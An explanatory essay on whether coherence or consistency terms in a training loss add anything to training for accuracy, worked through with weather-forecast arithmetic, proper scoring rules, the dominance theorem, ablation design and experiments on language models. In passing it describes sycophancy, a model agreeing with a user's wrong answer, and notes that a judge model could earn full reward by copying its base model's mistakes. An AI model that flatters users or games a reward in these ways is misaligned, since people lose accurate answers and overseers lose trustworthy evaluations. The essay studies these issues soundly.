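# Do coherence and consistency terms add anything to training for accuracy?

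## What is a coherence term, and what would make it redundant?

Training repeatedly adjusts a machine-learning model's internal parameters to lower a number called the loss, which measures how bad the model's outputs are. Usually the loss compares each output separately with something outside the model, such as a correct label, an observed outcome, or a person's preference. A coherence term, also called a consistency term, is an extra component of the loss that compares the model's outputs with one another. It rises when they conflict, whether or not any of them is correct.

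Adding a coherence term to training for accuracy may be redundant. True answers never contradict one another, so a model should become more coherent as it becomes more accurate. This may hold only in some settings, and it is hard to tell which without first defining what the coherence and accuracy terms measure and what would make the coherence term redundant.

### A forecast that contradicts itself

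Suppose a weather model gives a probability of 0.7 that it will rain tomorrow and, when asked separately, a probability of 0.5 that tomorrow will be dry. Exactly one of the two has to happen, so the probabilities should add up to 1, but they add up to 1.2.

A combined objective charges the model for both kinds of fault:

L = L_accuracy + λ · L_coherence

We can use the Brier score as the accuracy term. It squares the gap between each probability and what happened (1 for true, 0 for false) and adds the results, so if it rains, the score is (1 − 0.7)² + (0 − 0.5)² = 0.34. For the coherence term, we can square the amount by which the two probabilities miss a total of 1, which gives (0.7 + 0.5 − 1)² = 0.04. The loss is the accuracy term plus λ times the coherence term, so it is 0.38 with λ = 1 and 0.54 with λ = 5. With λ = 0, we train for accuracy alone. A good part of the appeal of coherence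 terms is that they need no labels, so we can compute this one today, before we know tomorrow's weather.

The squared excess follows from a general recipe. Hess and Levine (2024), in *How to Quantify the Coherence of a Set of Beliefs*, measure incoherence as the distance from the given probabilities to the nearest set that obeys the probability rules. Here that set is 0.6 for rain and 0.4 for dry, so each number moves by 0.1, and twice the sum of the squared moves is again 0.04. The economist Isaiah Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, proposes a penalty measured in money. Someone who can bet against the model at its own prices sells it half a unit on rain and half a unit on dry, collects 0.35 + 0.25 = 0.60, and pays out 0.50 whatever the weather. The guaranteed profit, 0.10 per unit staked, is the model's exploitability.

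*Position* (Pres, Li and colleagues, 2026) argues for using such terms in training language models generally, and writes the same objective as a quantity to maximise rather than minimise. It also lists two alternatives to the weighted sum: making coherence a hard constraint, or pulling the model towards the nearest coherent distribution of outputs. It keeps the accuracy term because coherence alone has trivial solutions. For example, a model that gives rain and dry a probability of 0.5 each every day has a coherence penalty of zero.

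Some methods called consistency training have no λ. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (Africa and Mani, 2026) compares seven methods. In five of them, the model writes its own training answers, a further step typically selects, filters or revises them, and the model then trains on the result as if it were labelled data. These methods have no weight to set to zero, so testing one means replacing the whole procedure with another.

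### What the accuracy term measures

Log loss, one of several scoring rules related to the Brier score, is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what happened. A forecast of 0.7 for rain has a log loss of 0.36 if it rains and 1.20 if it does not. The log loss for a confident mistake can be arbitrarily large, whereas the Brier score for one event never exceeds 1. Most of what a language model learns comes from training to reduce log loss on text.

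Both are proper scoring rules, which means that a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the probability it actually holds. *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules* (Predd, Osherson and colleagues, 2007) proves the main theorem linking such scores to coherence and gives a small example. Someone who thinks an event is 60% likely and reports 0.6 expects a Brier penalty of 0.24. Reporting 0.65 raises the expected penalty to 0.2425. If the penalty is instead the absolute gap between the report and the outcome, the honest report has the higher expected penalty, 0.48 compared with 0.47 for reporting 0.65.

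In reinforcement learning, the model generates an answer, and a checking program or another model gives that answer a number called the reward. The algorithm then makes high-reward answers more probable. The simplest reward is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for anything else.

A 0/1 reward depends only on whether the answer is correct, so it gives the model no reason to report a probability honestly. If the chance of rain is 0.6, a model that always answers "rain" earns 0.6 on average, while a model that answers "rain" 60% of the time earns 0.52. The model earns the most by always giving the more likely answer, whether that answer's probability is 0.6 or 0.99.

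Reward models, which give each response a score, need a different loss because their training data are people's choices between two responses to the same prompt. The Bradley-Terry loss turns the difference between the two scores into a probability that the person picks the first response, 1 / (1 + e^−(s₁ − s₂)), and then takes the log loss against the actual pick. Scores of 2 and 1 give a probability of 0.73, and a loss of 0.31 if the person picked the first response. This loss uses two outputs, but it is still an accuracy term because a human choice determines which score should be higher.

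### Why a proper score rewards responsiveness

A model is responsive to evidence when its outputs change with relevant information and stay the same when only irrelevant information changes. For example, its estimate of the chance of rain should go up when the barometer falls, but not when the question is typed in capitals.

A proper score rewards this without any addition, and the Brier score shows why, because it splits into three parts:

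Brier score = calibration error − resolution + uncertainty

We compute the parts by grouping the days by the probability the model gave. Calibration error, which meteorologists call reliability, is the average squared gap between that probability and the share of days in the group on which it rained. Resolution is the average squared gap between those shares and the overall share of rainy days, so it is large when the forecasts separate wet days from dry ones. Uncertainty is o(1 − o), where o is the overall share of rainy days, and the forecasts do not affect it.

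This weather example is adapted from *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (Charpentier and Fernandes Machado, 2026). On half of all days the barometer falls, and rain follows with probability 0.9. On the other half it rises, and the probability of rain is 0.1. It rains half the time, so uncertainty is 0.25. A forecaster who answers 0.5 every day is perfectly calibrated but loses 0.16 by ignoring the barometer. The last two rows below extend the paper's example with the same arithmetic.

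| Forecaster | Calibration error | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 every day | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 when the barometer falls, 0.1 when it rises | 0 | 0.16 | 0.09 |
| 1 when the barometer falls, 0 when it rises | 0.01 | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| 0.9 on odd dates, 0.1 on even dates | 0.16 | 0 | 0.41 |

The forecaster who follows the calendar does worse than the one who ignores everything, because the calendar follower's forecasts vary a lot in ways unrelated to the weather.

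Irrelevant wording can shift forecasts just as the calendar can, though by less. Suppose the good barometer-reader's forecasts shift by 0.05 with the phrasing of the question, so that it returns 0.95 for one phrasing and 0.85 for another on falling days, and 0.15 and 0.05 on rising days. If the phrasing is unrelated to the weather, the Brier score gets worse by 0.05², or 0.0025. A proper score therefore already penalizes sensitivity to irrelevant wording, but only slightly, and only for phrasings that occur in the training data with an outcome attached. A coherence term that squares the gap between the two forecasts gives a penalty of 0.01 and needs no outcome.

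*Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (Bröcker, 2008) derives the same split for every strictly proper score on outcomes with finitely many categories, including log loss. It also shows that if one forecaster could imitate another's forecasts by adding noise to its own, the first has at least as much resolution as the second. But more resolution does not guarantee a better total score. Someone who reads the barometer backwards, forecasting 0.1 when it falls and 0.9 when it rises, has the same resolution as the competent reader, 0.16, but a Brier score of 0.73.

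*A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) points out that the split is useful only when several cases share the same forecast. If every forecast is different, each group contains one case, the resolution and uncertainty terms cancel, and the "calibration error" equals the whole score.

A 0/1 reward gives much less incentive to use evidence than the Brier score does. If evidence raises the chance of rain from 0.6 to 0.9, raising the forecast to match improves the expected Brier score, but the best answer under a 0/1 reward is still "rain". So whether an objective already rewards the use of evidence depends on which accuracy term it contains.

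### What has to agree with what

"Coherence" covers several relations between outputs, and a term that enforces one of them may do nothing for another.

Some terms link logically related statements. In Hess and Levine's example, the probability of "warm and rainy" plus the probability of "cold and rainy" must equal the probability of "rainy". The rule about rain and dry is the simplest case.

Other terms link rewordings of one question. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) uses such a term as a baseline. Each training batch contains an example in all its phrasings, and the term penalises the divergence between the model's average output distributions for every pair of phrasings. A question with an irrelevant addition also counts as a rewording. For example, the greatest common divisor of 56 and 21 is still 7 when the user adds "I think it's 14". Africa and Mani use this case to illustrate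 sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user.

Estimates can also conflict over time. Suppose that on Monday a model gives Friday a 0.5 chance of rain. On Tuesday the barometer is equally likely to fall or rise, and the model would move to 0.9 if it falls and 0.3 if it rises. The average of those is 0.6, so Monday's 0.5 conflicts with the model's own future forecasts. Today's estimate should equal the average of tomorrow's possible estimates, which statisticians call a martingale property. Andrews cites work by Kim and colleagues, who train language models on a loss for a version of this property.

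Verdicts can also be checked for coherence. A judge model, which assesses text, might check a message against each of several rules and then against the whole set. If it finds that the message breaks one rule, it should not then find that it breaks none. *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (2026) turns this requirement into a reward. Before training, the base model judges the message against each rule separately, twice. During training, the judge's verdict on the whole set earns a higher reward the better it fits those earlier verdicts. For example, if the base model finds both times that the message doesn't break rule A, but gives one verdict each way on rule B, then "yes, it breaks a rule" earns 0.5, "no" earns 0.5 and "unsure" earns nothing.

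Finally, a model's reasoning should match its answer. If the model writes that the falling barometer decided its forecast, then changing the prompt to a rising barometer should change the forecast. *Self-CTRL* (2026) trains on a similar relation, scoring whether the model's stated rule correctly predicts its behavior. A model scores low if it states a rule against some request and then complies with the request. Training can fix the mismatch by making the model refuse or by relaxing the rule.

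Pres and colleagues call the relation between rewordings an invariance (the output must stay the same when the input changes) and the logical relation an equivariance (the outputs must change together). A constant output satisfies every invariance, so a term that enforces only invariances supports the part of responsiveness that requires outputs to stay the same and contributes nothing to the part that requires them to change.

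### Three things "redundant" can mean

A component is redundant if removing it leaves the outcome of interest unchanged. People who argue about coherence terms often have different outcomes in mind, and a small data set is enough to distinguish these outcomes.

Suppose the true chance of rain is 0.6 every day, and the model has no information that distinguishes one day from another. In its training data, ten days are paired with the question "Will it rain?", and seven of them are wet. Ten other days are paired with the question "Will it be dry?", and five of them are dry. If the model fits each question separately, training on the Brier score alone leads it to predict 0.7 for rain and 0.5 for dry, the incoherent pair from before.

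In one sense, a coherence term is redundant if it leaves the ideal optimum unchanged. With unlimited data, the observed shares would settle at 0.6 and 0.4, which are coherent. The coherence penalty is never negative and is zero at that point, so adding it cannot move the optimum, whatever the value of λ. Pres and colleagues concede something similar for language models, writing that consistency may emerge at scale from scoring outputs one at a time, provided that the process behind the data is regular enough, the model is expressive enough and the data are broad enough.

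Another meaning concerns the model that training actually delivers. With only the twenty days above, the combined objective ends up somewhere else: at about 0.63 and 0.43 when λ = 1, and at about 0.605 and 0.405 when λ = 10. The term is redundant at the ideal optimum and it still changes the trained model. (For large models "the same trained model" has to be a loose notion, since two runs with different random seeds never match exactly. The sensible question is whether the term changes more than a new seed would.)

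The remaining meaning of "redundant" concerns held-out accuracy, or accuracy on cases the model did not train on. If the test only checks whether a forecast puts the chance of rain above 0.5, forecasts of 0.7, 0.63 and 0.605 all get the same mark, so the term is redundant even though the models differ. Under the Brier score, the term helps, because it brought both probabilities closer to the truth. The example favors the term, though. If three of the ten days had been dry instead of five, the model would have learned 0.7 and 0.3. These are coherent but exactly as far from the truth as 0.7 and 0.5, so the term would have had nothing to correct.

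So we can conclude little about a trained model from an argument about the ideal optimum. Two models can also be equally accurate while one is much harder to exploit. A claim that a coherence term is redundant is therefore incomplete without a specific outcome, such as held-out Brier score, exploitability, or sycophancy.

### What a fair test requires

The natural experiment is an ablation: remove the term, train again, and compare. It is easy to do this badly.

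A coherence term usually comes with extra data, such as reworded or negated questions, which may help on its own. Overlooking this is the most common mistake in testing whether the term is redundant. The control should therefore train on the same questions with only the accuracy term. If the method trains the model on answers it wrote itself, the control should do the same without the consistency step. Africa and Mani included such a control, in which the model writes one answer per prompt, with no selection among candidates. It reproduced part of the effect that a cruder comparison would have credited to consistency.

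The weights on the other components have to match as well. Some objectives take the form (1 − λ) · L_accuracy + λ · L_coherence. Raising λ from 0 to 0.5 halves the weight on the accuracy term, so a drop in accuracy might come from that smaller weight or from the added coherence term. Training compute also has to match, since a term that compares outputs requires at least two of them per comparison.

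An experimenter should try several values of λ. In the twenty-day example, λ = 0.1 moves the forecasts only to about 0.68 and 0.48, and an experimenter who stopped there would report that the term does almost nothing. A very large λ can outweigh the labels. But if the experimenter tries five values, the best of them will tend to beat a single control by luck, so λ should be chosen on data that play no part in the final comparison.

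Results also vary by chance with the random seed, which affects things like the order of the data. Africa and Mani ran five seeds for their models of 7 to 20 billion parameters, but only one for the 70-billion-parameter models because of the cost. The standard deviations of their effects often exceeded the means, so their main measure was the share of runs that moved in a given direction. With that much spread, comparing a single pair of runs would provide almost no evidence of an effect.

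Lastly, the outcome should be something that the term does not itself train. If the penalty pushes the probabilities of rain and dry towards a total of 1, testing whether they total 1 shows little more than that the optimiser works. In *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, for example, the reward uses reference verdicts from the base model. A judge could therefore get the maximum reward by repeating every mistake the base model makes, and only verdicts from an independent source would reveal those mistakes. Better outcomes are the Brier score on questions with known answers, or a relation that the penalty left out, such as the rule that "warm and rainy" cannot be more probable than "rainy". Even a model that satisfied every such relation could still be inaccurate. As Andrews says of his own proposal, a model can satisfy all the axioms of rational choice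 and still have terrible beliefs and goals.

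## Does accuracy already imply coherence?

For many accuracy terms, accuracy does imply coherence, at least for a model that reaches the best possible score. The argument relies on a theorem about proper scoring rules: for any incoherent forecast, some coherent forecast gets a better score whatever happens. An incoherent forecast therefore cannot minimise the loss, so a coherence term has nothing to correct at the optimum.

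### The dominance theorem

According to Kelley's *On Accuracy and Coherence with Infinite Opinion Sets* (2020), Bruno de Finetti proved the theorem for the Brier score in 1974, and Predd and colleagues extended it to other proper scores. Dennis Lindley had published a generalisation in 1982, but in his version the forecasts become coherent only after the numbers are transformed.

A forecast here is a list of probabilities, one for each event on a fixed, finite list. A world is one way in which all the events could turn out together, written as a list of ones and zeros. For rain and dry there are two worlds, (1, 0) and (0, 1). The penalty is the sum of the scores for the separate events, and one forecast dominates another if its penalty is lower in every world. For any continuous proper score, Predd and colleagues prove two things:

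- For every incoherent forecast, some coherent forecast dominates it.
- For a coherent forecast, no other forecast does at least as well in every world.

Their example has two events, such as "warm and rainy" and "rainy", where the second must happen if the first does. A forecast of 0.95 for warm and rainy and 0.55 for rainy is incoherent. The coherent forecast of 0.6 and 0.9 has a lower Brier penalty in all three worlds. The last column adds the coherent forecast nearest to the incoherent one, 0.75 for both events.

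| What happens | 0.95 and 0.55 (incoherent) | 0.6 and 0.9 | 0.75 and 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm and rainy | 0.205 | 0.17 | 0.125 |
| Cold and rainy | 1.105 | 0.37 | 0.625 |
| Dry | 1.205 | 1.17 | 1.125 |

Both coherent forecasts dominate the incoherent one, but neither dominates the other.

### Why the nearest coherent forecast does better

For the Brier score, the proof is geometric. The penalty for a forecast f in a world w is the squared distance between them, |f − w|². The coherent forecasts are exactly the weighted averages of the worlds, because a probability distribution assigns each world a weight, and the probability of an event is the total weight of the worlds in which it happens. This set is convex, meaning that the line segment between any two of its points lies within it.

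Let f be incoherent, let g be the coherent forecast nearest to f, and let w be any world. Now move from g a small fraction ε of the way towards w. The new point is still coherent, so it cannot be closer to f than g is:

|(f − g) − ε(w − g)|² ≥ |f − g|²

Expanding the left side and dividing by ε gives 2(f − g)·(w − g) ≤ ε|w − g|². This holds however small ε is, so (f − g)·(w − g) cannot be positive. In the picture, the lines from g to f and from g to w meet at an angle of at least 90 degrees. It follows that

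|f − w|² = |f − g|² + |g − w|² − 2(f − g)·(w − g) ≥ |f − g|² + |g − w|²

So replacing f with g lowers the penalty in every world, by at least the squared distance between them.

To prove the other half of the theorem, suppose f is coherent and some forecast h does at least as well in every world, so that |h − w|² − |f − w|² is never positive. The |w|² terms cancel, so averaging this difference over the worlds, with the weights that make up f, gives its value at w = f, which is |h − f|². This average cannot be positive because none of the differences is, so h and f are the same forecast.

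The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* (2011) gives an example in which someone assigns a probability of 0.6 to an event A and 0.6 to not-A. The penalty is 0.4² + 0.6² = 0.52 whether or not A happens. The nearest coherent forecast, 0.5 and 0.5, has a penalty of 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.50 either way. The reduction of 0.02 equals the squared distance between the two forecasts, 0.1² + 0.1².

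The gain can also be larger than the squared distance. In the table above, the squared distance from 0.95 and 0.55 to 0.75 and 0.75 is 0.08. The penalty falls by 0.08 if the day is dry or if it is warm and rainy, but by 0.48 if it is cold and rainy.

The proof uses only the facts that the coherent set is convex and contains every world. Dragonevskiy (2026) points out in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* that the same argument therefore works when we enforce only some of the probability rules. Moving to the nearest forecast that satisfies those rules still improves the Brier score in every world, even if the new forecast breaks other rules.

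### The Brier score already contains the coherence penalty

For rain and dry, the angle at g is exactly 90 degrees in both worlds, so the inequality becomes an equation:

Brier(f) = Brier(g) + ½ · (p_rain + p_dry − 1)²

The squared bracket is the coherence term we added to the weather model's loss earlier. So the Brier score already contains it with a weight of ½, and adding λ times the term raises the weight to ½ + λ. Setting λ = 1 triples the weight. This is the clearest sense I can think of in which a coherence term might be redundant.

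The equation holds only when training scores both forecasts for the same day. If one of them has no label, the Brier score does not depend on their sum.

The guarantee also covers only the total penalty, so a single answer can get worse. In a 2012 objection described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Easwaran and Fitelson imagine a coin with a known 0.7 chance of heads and someone who gives 0.7 to heads and 0.6 to tails. Every forecast that dominates this one under the Brier score changes the 0.7, which was correct. The nearest coherent forecast, 0.55 and 0.45, lowers the expected total penalty from 0.51 to 0.465 but raises the expected penalty for heads from 0.21 to 0.2325. Training on labels for both questions would lead a model to 0.7 and 0.3. The coherence term moves both numbers by the same amount because it contains no information about which one is wrong.

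### Which accuracy terms qualify

Each proper score has its own measure of distance, which Hess and Levine define as the expected extra penalty for forecasting q when the true probability is p. For the Brier score this is the squared gap between p and q, and for log loss it is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another. The angle argument carries over, so the gain in every world is again at least the distance to the nearest coherent forecast. Under log loss, the total penalty for 0.6 and 0.6 is 1.427 whatever happens, while for 0.5 and 0.5 it is 1.386. The nearest coherent forecast can depend on the score. For 0.7 and 0.5, it is 0.6 and 0.4 under the Brier score but about 0.604 and 0.396 under log loss.

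The theorem does not require the penalty to be a sum over events. Pruss (2021), in *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Domination Results for Proper Scoring Rules*, credits Nielsen and himself with correct proofs for continuous scores that are not such sums, and then replaces continuity with a weaker condition.

The assumption that the score is proper is much harder to give up. *Circularity in the Scoring Rule Vindication of Probabilities* considers replacing the square in the Brier score with another power. If we use the absolute gap for two possible outcomes, forecasts of 0.6 and 0.6 get a total penalty of 1.00 whichever outcome occurs, and so do 0.5 and 0.5, so coherence brings no gain. With three possible outcomes, the absolute gap favors incoherence, since a forecast of one third for each gets a penalty of 1.33 and a forecast of zero for each gets 1.00. If we cube the gaps instead,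 the best equal forecast for three outcomes is about 0.41 each, which sums to 1.24 rather than 1. The chapter concludes that the theorem implicitly assumes probabilities through the choice of score. This is a serious objection to using the theorem to prove that rational beliefs must be probabilities, but it matters less for training, where someone has chosen the loss and we only need to know whether it is proper.

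Predd and colleagues allow a different proper score for each event, so training may count some questions more than others. But the philosopher Ben Levinstein showed that the weight must not depend on the outcome, because that can make a proper score improper. Suppose we triple the loss on every question whose answer turns out to be yes, perhaps because such cases are rare. If the chance of rain is 0.5, the forecasts with the lowest expected loss are 0.75 for rain and 0.75 for no rain.

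When each answer earns 1 if correct and 0 if not, the answers with the highest expected reward can contradict one another. Suppose tomorrow will be sunny with probability 0.4, cloudy with probability 0.3 or rainy with probability 0.3, and we ask about each separately. The most likely answer to each question is "no", although one of the three must happen. Answering "no" to all three earns 2 on average, while the best consistent set of answers, "yes" to sunny and "no" to the others, earns 1.8. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the same point with a lottery in which each ticket will very probably lose but one must win. So when reinforcement learning rewards separate yes/no answers for being correct, even a perfectly trained model may be inconsistent, and a consistency term would then lower its reward.

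### Forecasts that change over time

Accuracy also links today's forecast to tomorrow's. Let Y be 1 if it rains on Friday and 0 if it does not. Given some information, the best forecast under the Brier score is the average of Y over all cases with the same information. Statisticians call this the conditional expectation, and we can write it as X. For any other forecast Z based on that information,

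E(Z − Y)² = E(Z − X)² + E(X − Y)²

where E is the average over all cases. There is no cross term because, among cases with the same information, Z − X is constant and X − Y averages to zero. *Bregman variation of semimartingales* (2024) proves the same identity for a wide class of Bregman divergences, the family of distances to which the squared gap belongs.

Now suppose that on Tuesday the model has new information and still has everything it had on Monday. Monday's best forecast is the average of Y over all cases that look alike on Monday. We can take this average in two steps, first within each group of cases that also look alike on Tuesday, and then across the groups. The first step produces Tuesday's best forecasts, so the second gives

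E(X_Tuesday | Monday's information) = X_Monday

This is the martingale property introduced earlier. It can fail if the model loses some of Monday's information by Tuesday, for instance because the text no longer fits in its input.

In the earlier example, the model forecast 0.5 on Monday, although its possible Tuesday forecasts, 0.9 and 0.3, averaged 0.6. If Tuesday's forecasts are right, Monday's best forecast is 0.6, with an expected Brier score of 0.24, compared with 0.25 for the model's 0.5. The difference of 0.01 is the squared gap between 0.5 and 0.6, so the accuracy term again penalizes the incoherence without a separate coherence term. Tuesday's expected score is 0.15, which is 0.09 better than the score of Monday's best forecast. This improvement equals the average squared revision from 0.6 to Tuesday's forecast, 0.3².

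This result is weaker than dominance because it holds only on average. If Friday turns out dry, Monday's forecast of 0.5 gets a penalty of 0.25, while the better-founded 0.6 gets a larger penalty of 0.36. The advantage of the better-founded forecast shows up in training only over many Mondays.

Philosophers use a similar accuracy argument to defend conditionalization, the rule that a new probability should equal the old one conditional on what has been learned. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the original arguments support planning to update by this rule, which is slightly different from actually updating by it. The difference matters for people because they can abandon a plan. A trained model with fixed parameters is more like the plan itself, since it already assigns a forecast to every input it might receive.

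### Coherence does not imply accuracy

Coherence does not imply accuracy. A forecaster who gives rain its base rate of 0.5 every day, and dry weather 0.5 as well, ignores all evidence but is still perfectly coherent. The two probabilities always add up to 1, they stay the same however the question is worded, and today's forecast equals the average of tomorrow's possible forecasts because the forecast never changes.

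Reporting the base rate is sensible for a forecaster with no better information. The meteorologist Glenn Brier, who proposed the score in 1950, wrote that it encourages forecasters without skill to predict the long-run frequencies. But a coherence term gives the same zero to a forecaster who has a barometer and ignores it. It even gives zero to one who predicts rain when the barometer indicates dry weather and dry weather when it indicates rain, provided that their probabilities for the two add up to 1.

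Dominance cannot separate these forecasters either. On a day when the barometer falls but no rain comes, the forecaster who always answers 0.5 for rain gets a penalty of 0.25, while the competent barometer-reader, who said 0.9, gets 0.81. The barometer-reader does better only over many days. An incoherent forecast can also be far more accurate than most coherent ones. On a wet day, a forecast of 0.95 for rain and 0.15 for dry gets a total penalty of 0.025, compared with 0.50 for a forecast of 0.5 for each. The theorem guarantees only that some coherent forecast does better still, such as 0.9 and 0.1, which gets a penalty of 0.02.

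This failure occurs in real training. When Dragonevskiy trained language models only to avoid guaranteed betting losses, half of the runs collapsed into uninformative answers.

### What the redundancy argument needs

Training for accuracy produces coherence only if it scores every related question with a proper scoring rule, using labels that agree with one another. The model class must also be able to express the true probabilities, there must be enough data, and the optimisation must succeed.

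The first requirement is that the model is scored on a fixed list of questions, because the theorem assumes a fixed list of events. A model that never receives a label for "Will it be dry?" has no accuracy loss on that question, however badly its answer fits its forecast for rain. The model also must not be able to choose which questions it answers. In the example with A and not-A, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that answering 0.5 for both gives a total penalty of 0.50, while answering 0.5 for A and skipping not-A gives only 0.25. Averaging the penalty over questions does not fix this, because a forecaster can then get a penalty of zero by answering only a question whose answer is certain. So if a model may decline to answer, dropping a question can improve its score more than reconciling two answers.

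The proof assumes that each list of labels describes a possible world, so the labels have to agree with each other. Suppose the rain labels come from a station that records rain on 60% of days, and the dry labels come from another station whose gauge misses drizzle and records 50% of days as dry. The best forecasts are then 0.6 and 0.5, which sum to more than 1, and more data from the same stations won't change them. Dragonevskiy proves a related result for log loss on text by two authors who contradict each other.

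The outcome must also not depend on the forecast. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a mind-reader who makes X true if someone gives exactly 0.8 to X and 0.1 to not-X, and otherwise makes the outcome go against the forecast. The coherent forecast of 0.85 and 0.15 would score better whether X is true or false, but anyone who switches to it makes X false and gets a penalty of 1.445 instead of 0.05. Past weather records satisfy this condition, but forecasts that people act on, such as a prediction of a bank run, may not.

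If a model class is limited, its most accurate forecasts can be incoherent. Suppose a model can use the barometer to forecast rain but must give the same forecast for dry every day. If the true chance of rain is 0.9 when the barometer falls and 0.1 otherwise, the model's best rain forecasts equal those chances, and its best fixed forecast for dry is 0.5. On days when the barometer falls, the rain and dry forecasts add up to 1.4. A coherence term with λ = 1 would pull the correct rain forecast of 0.9 down to 0.7.

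Dragonevskiy gives a general reason to expect such limits. Checking whether probabilities for logically related statements are coherent is NP-complete, so no known algorithm does it efficiently in every case. The paper infers that any bounded system can be coherent only to a degree, but this does not follow. A model could be fully coherent with little computation if it gave every statement a probability of 1 or 0 according to one complete description of the world. But a bounded system may not be able to be both coherent and accurate.

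Ample data matter because estimates from separate samples have different errors. In the twenty-day example, the model became incoherent because the two questions had labels from different days. If both questions had labels for all twenty days, the observed shares would have added up to 1, and training on the Brier score alone would have produced a coherent pair of probabilities. When each question has few labels, a coherence term can cancel part of the sampling error.

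Optimisation never succeeds completely, and a small shortfall in accuracy allows a much more noticeable incoherence. If a model's expected Brier penalty for rain and dry is ε above the best possible, its two forecasts can miss a total of 1 by as much as √(2ε). For ε = 0.01 that is 0.14, enough to guarantee a bettor a profit of 0.07 per unit staked. Because the shortfall is an average, it can also be small when a model is rarely but severely incoherent. Suppose a model gives the true probabilities on 99 days, but on the hundredth, when rain and dry are equally likely, gives each a probability of 1. Its average penalty is only 0.005 above the best possible.

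## Why are models trained for accuracy still incoherent?

Language models learn mostly from text whose authors contradict one another, and much of their later training rewards correct answers without scoring any probabilities. They also answer related questions in separate sessions, with nothing to keep the answers consistent. So the conditions under which accuracy would guarantee coherence rarely hold. In most comparisons the more accurate models are also more coherent, but this correlation doesn't establish that training for one will produce the other.

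### Authors who disagree

The dominance theorem assumes that labels agree with one another. Dragonevskiy works out what happens when they come from two authors who don't.

Suppose the two authors have written equally many texts about coffee. The first always claims that coffee is bad for the heart and usually writes formally. The second always denies this claim and usually writes casually. Each uses their usual style in a fraction (1 + ρ)/2 of their texts, so style gives no information about the author at ρ = 0 and identifies the author with certainty at ρ = 1.

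Log loss is lowest when the model's probability equals the actual share of such texts that make the claim. By Bayes' rule, the first author's share of the formal texts is

½ · (1 + ρ)/2 ÷ [½ · (1 + ρ)/2 + ½ · (1 − ρ)/2] = (1 + ρ)/2

The best possible model therefore gives the claim a probability of (1 + ρ)/2 in a formal text and (1 − ρ)/2 in a casual one. With ρ = 0.6, these are 0.8 and 0.2.

Someone who can bet against the model in both styles can buy a bet on the claim at 0.2 and sell it at 0.8. The two bets cancel whether or not coffee is bad for the heart, so the bettor keeps 0.6, which is ρ. Dragonevskiy gives ρ as the exploitability too, but the bettor has staked two units, so the profit per unit staked is ρ/2, or 0.3.

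Within one style the model is coherent. In formal text, for example, it gives 0.8 to the claim and 0.2 to its denial. Log loss scores its forecasts of whether the writer of a formal text makes the claim and whether the writer of a casual text does, and the correct forecasts are 0.8 for formal text and 0.2 for casual text. The dominance theorem does not rule out this gap, because the training data never contain both questions about the same event. More text or a larger model only brings the forecasts closer to these values, and any other proper score has the same optimum.

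So with this corpus a coherence term is not redundant even at the ideal optimum, but it makes the model predict text less well. If the model has to give one probability in both styles, the best choice is 0.5, and the average log loss rises from 0.50 to 0.69. That 0.5 is only the share of texts on each side, which may have little to do with the effects of coffee.

One objection is that giving different answers to reworded questions is not an error, because style is evidence about the author and a forecaster's answers should change with the evidence. Dragonevskiy agrees that this describes the corpus but replies that it stops being true when people use the model. A user who asks about coffee formally and another who asks casually both want to know about coffee, and their style is not evidence about it. The log loss contains no information about which rewordings a deployer regards as equivalent,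 so the model cannot learn to ignore them.

I think the reply succeeds, but it makes the result more modest. The incoherence comes from using a text predictor to answer questions, and a coherence term fixes it only if someone supplies a list of rewordings that should get the same answer. But wording is sometimes evidence about the right answer. If someone asks in Australian slang when summer starts, the right answer is probably "December", and a term that forced the same answer for every dialect would make the model less responsive to that evidence.

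Dragonevskiy's further claim that only a term comparing contexts can close the gap is too strong. Labels that give the same answer in both styles would also close it, because the best forecast would then be the same in both. Chat models get some training of this kind after learning to predict text, and the theorem does not cover that training.

Dragonevskiy tested four small instruction-tuned models, three sizes of Qwen2.5 and one SmolLM3, for incoherence on 600 groups of related statements. Within a single question format the models were nearly coherent. The highest median exploitability was 0.024, below the 0.05 cutoff Dragonevskiy had set in advance for abandoning the project. The models were also compared across two formats, a Russian yes/no question and an English true/false question. There, a bettor could guarantee an average profit per unit staked of 0.151 against the 1.5-billion-parameter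 Qwen model, 0.021 against the 3-billion and 0.064 against the 7-billion, so incoherence across formats did not fall steadily with size.

This pattern fits the theorem, but as Dragonevskiy concedes, finding it after the fact does not test the theorem. There are also simpler explanations. One format is in Russian and the other in English, so a model that reads Russian less well would show a gap too. The 7-billion model was almost perfectly coherent about capital cities. It was worst at comparing the heights of two mountains or the lengths of two rivers, where the median guaranteed profit was above 0.4, out of a maximum of 0.5 for a bet on two such statements. Few authors disagree about the height of mountains, so patchy knowledge seems a more likely cause there than a corpus of opposed authors.

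### Rewards that ignore the stated probability

Reinforcement learning with a 0/1 reward breaks another condition, that the score be proper. Suppose a model writes "rain" and then "confidence: 70%", and the reward checks only the word "rain". On a wet day, answering "rain" with 55% confidence earns the same reward as answering "rain" with 95%, so on average training favors neither number. The stated confidence may still drift, because the same parameters produce both it and the answer, and the reward doesn't correct the drift.

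Another common way to read a probability from the model is to take its chance of answering "yes". A 0/1 reward does affect this number, but it pushes it towards 0 or 1. In the earlier example of a day that will be sunny, cloudy or rainy, the model earned the most by answering "no" to all three questions, so its probability of "yes" is zero for each. A bettor can then buy a third of a unit on each outcome at no cost and collect a third of a unit whatever the weather. The model therefore has an exploitability of one third even though it earns the highest expected reward.

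If the reward instead applies a proper score to the stated number, the argument from accuracy to coherence applies again, provided the other conditions hold.

### Questions answered one at a time

Whether an answer is coherent depends on how the model would answer other questions, but nothing in particular prompts a model to work out those answers when it is given only one question. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) shows how much this matters.

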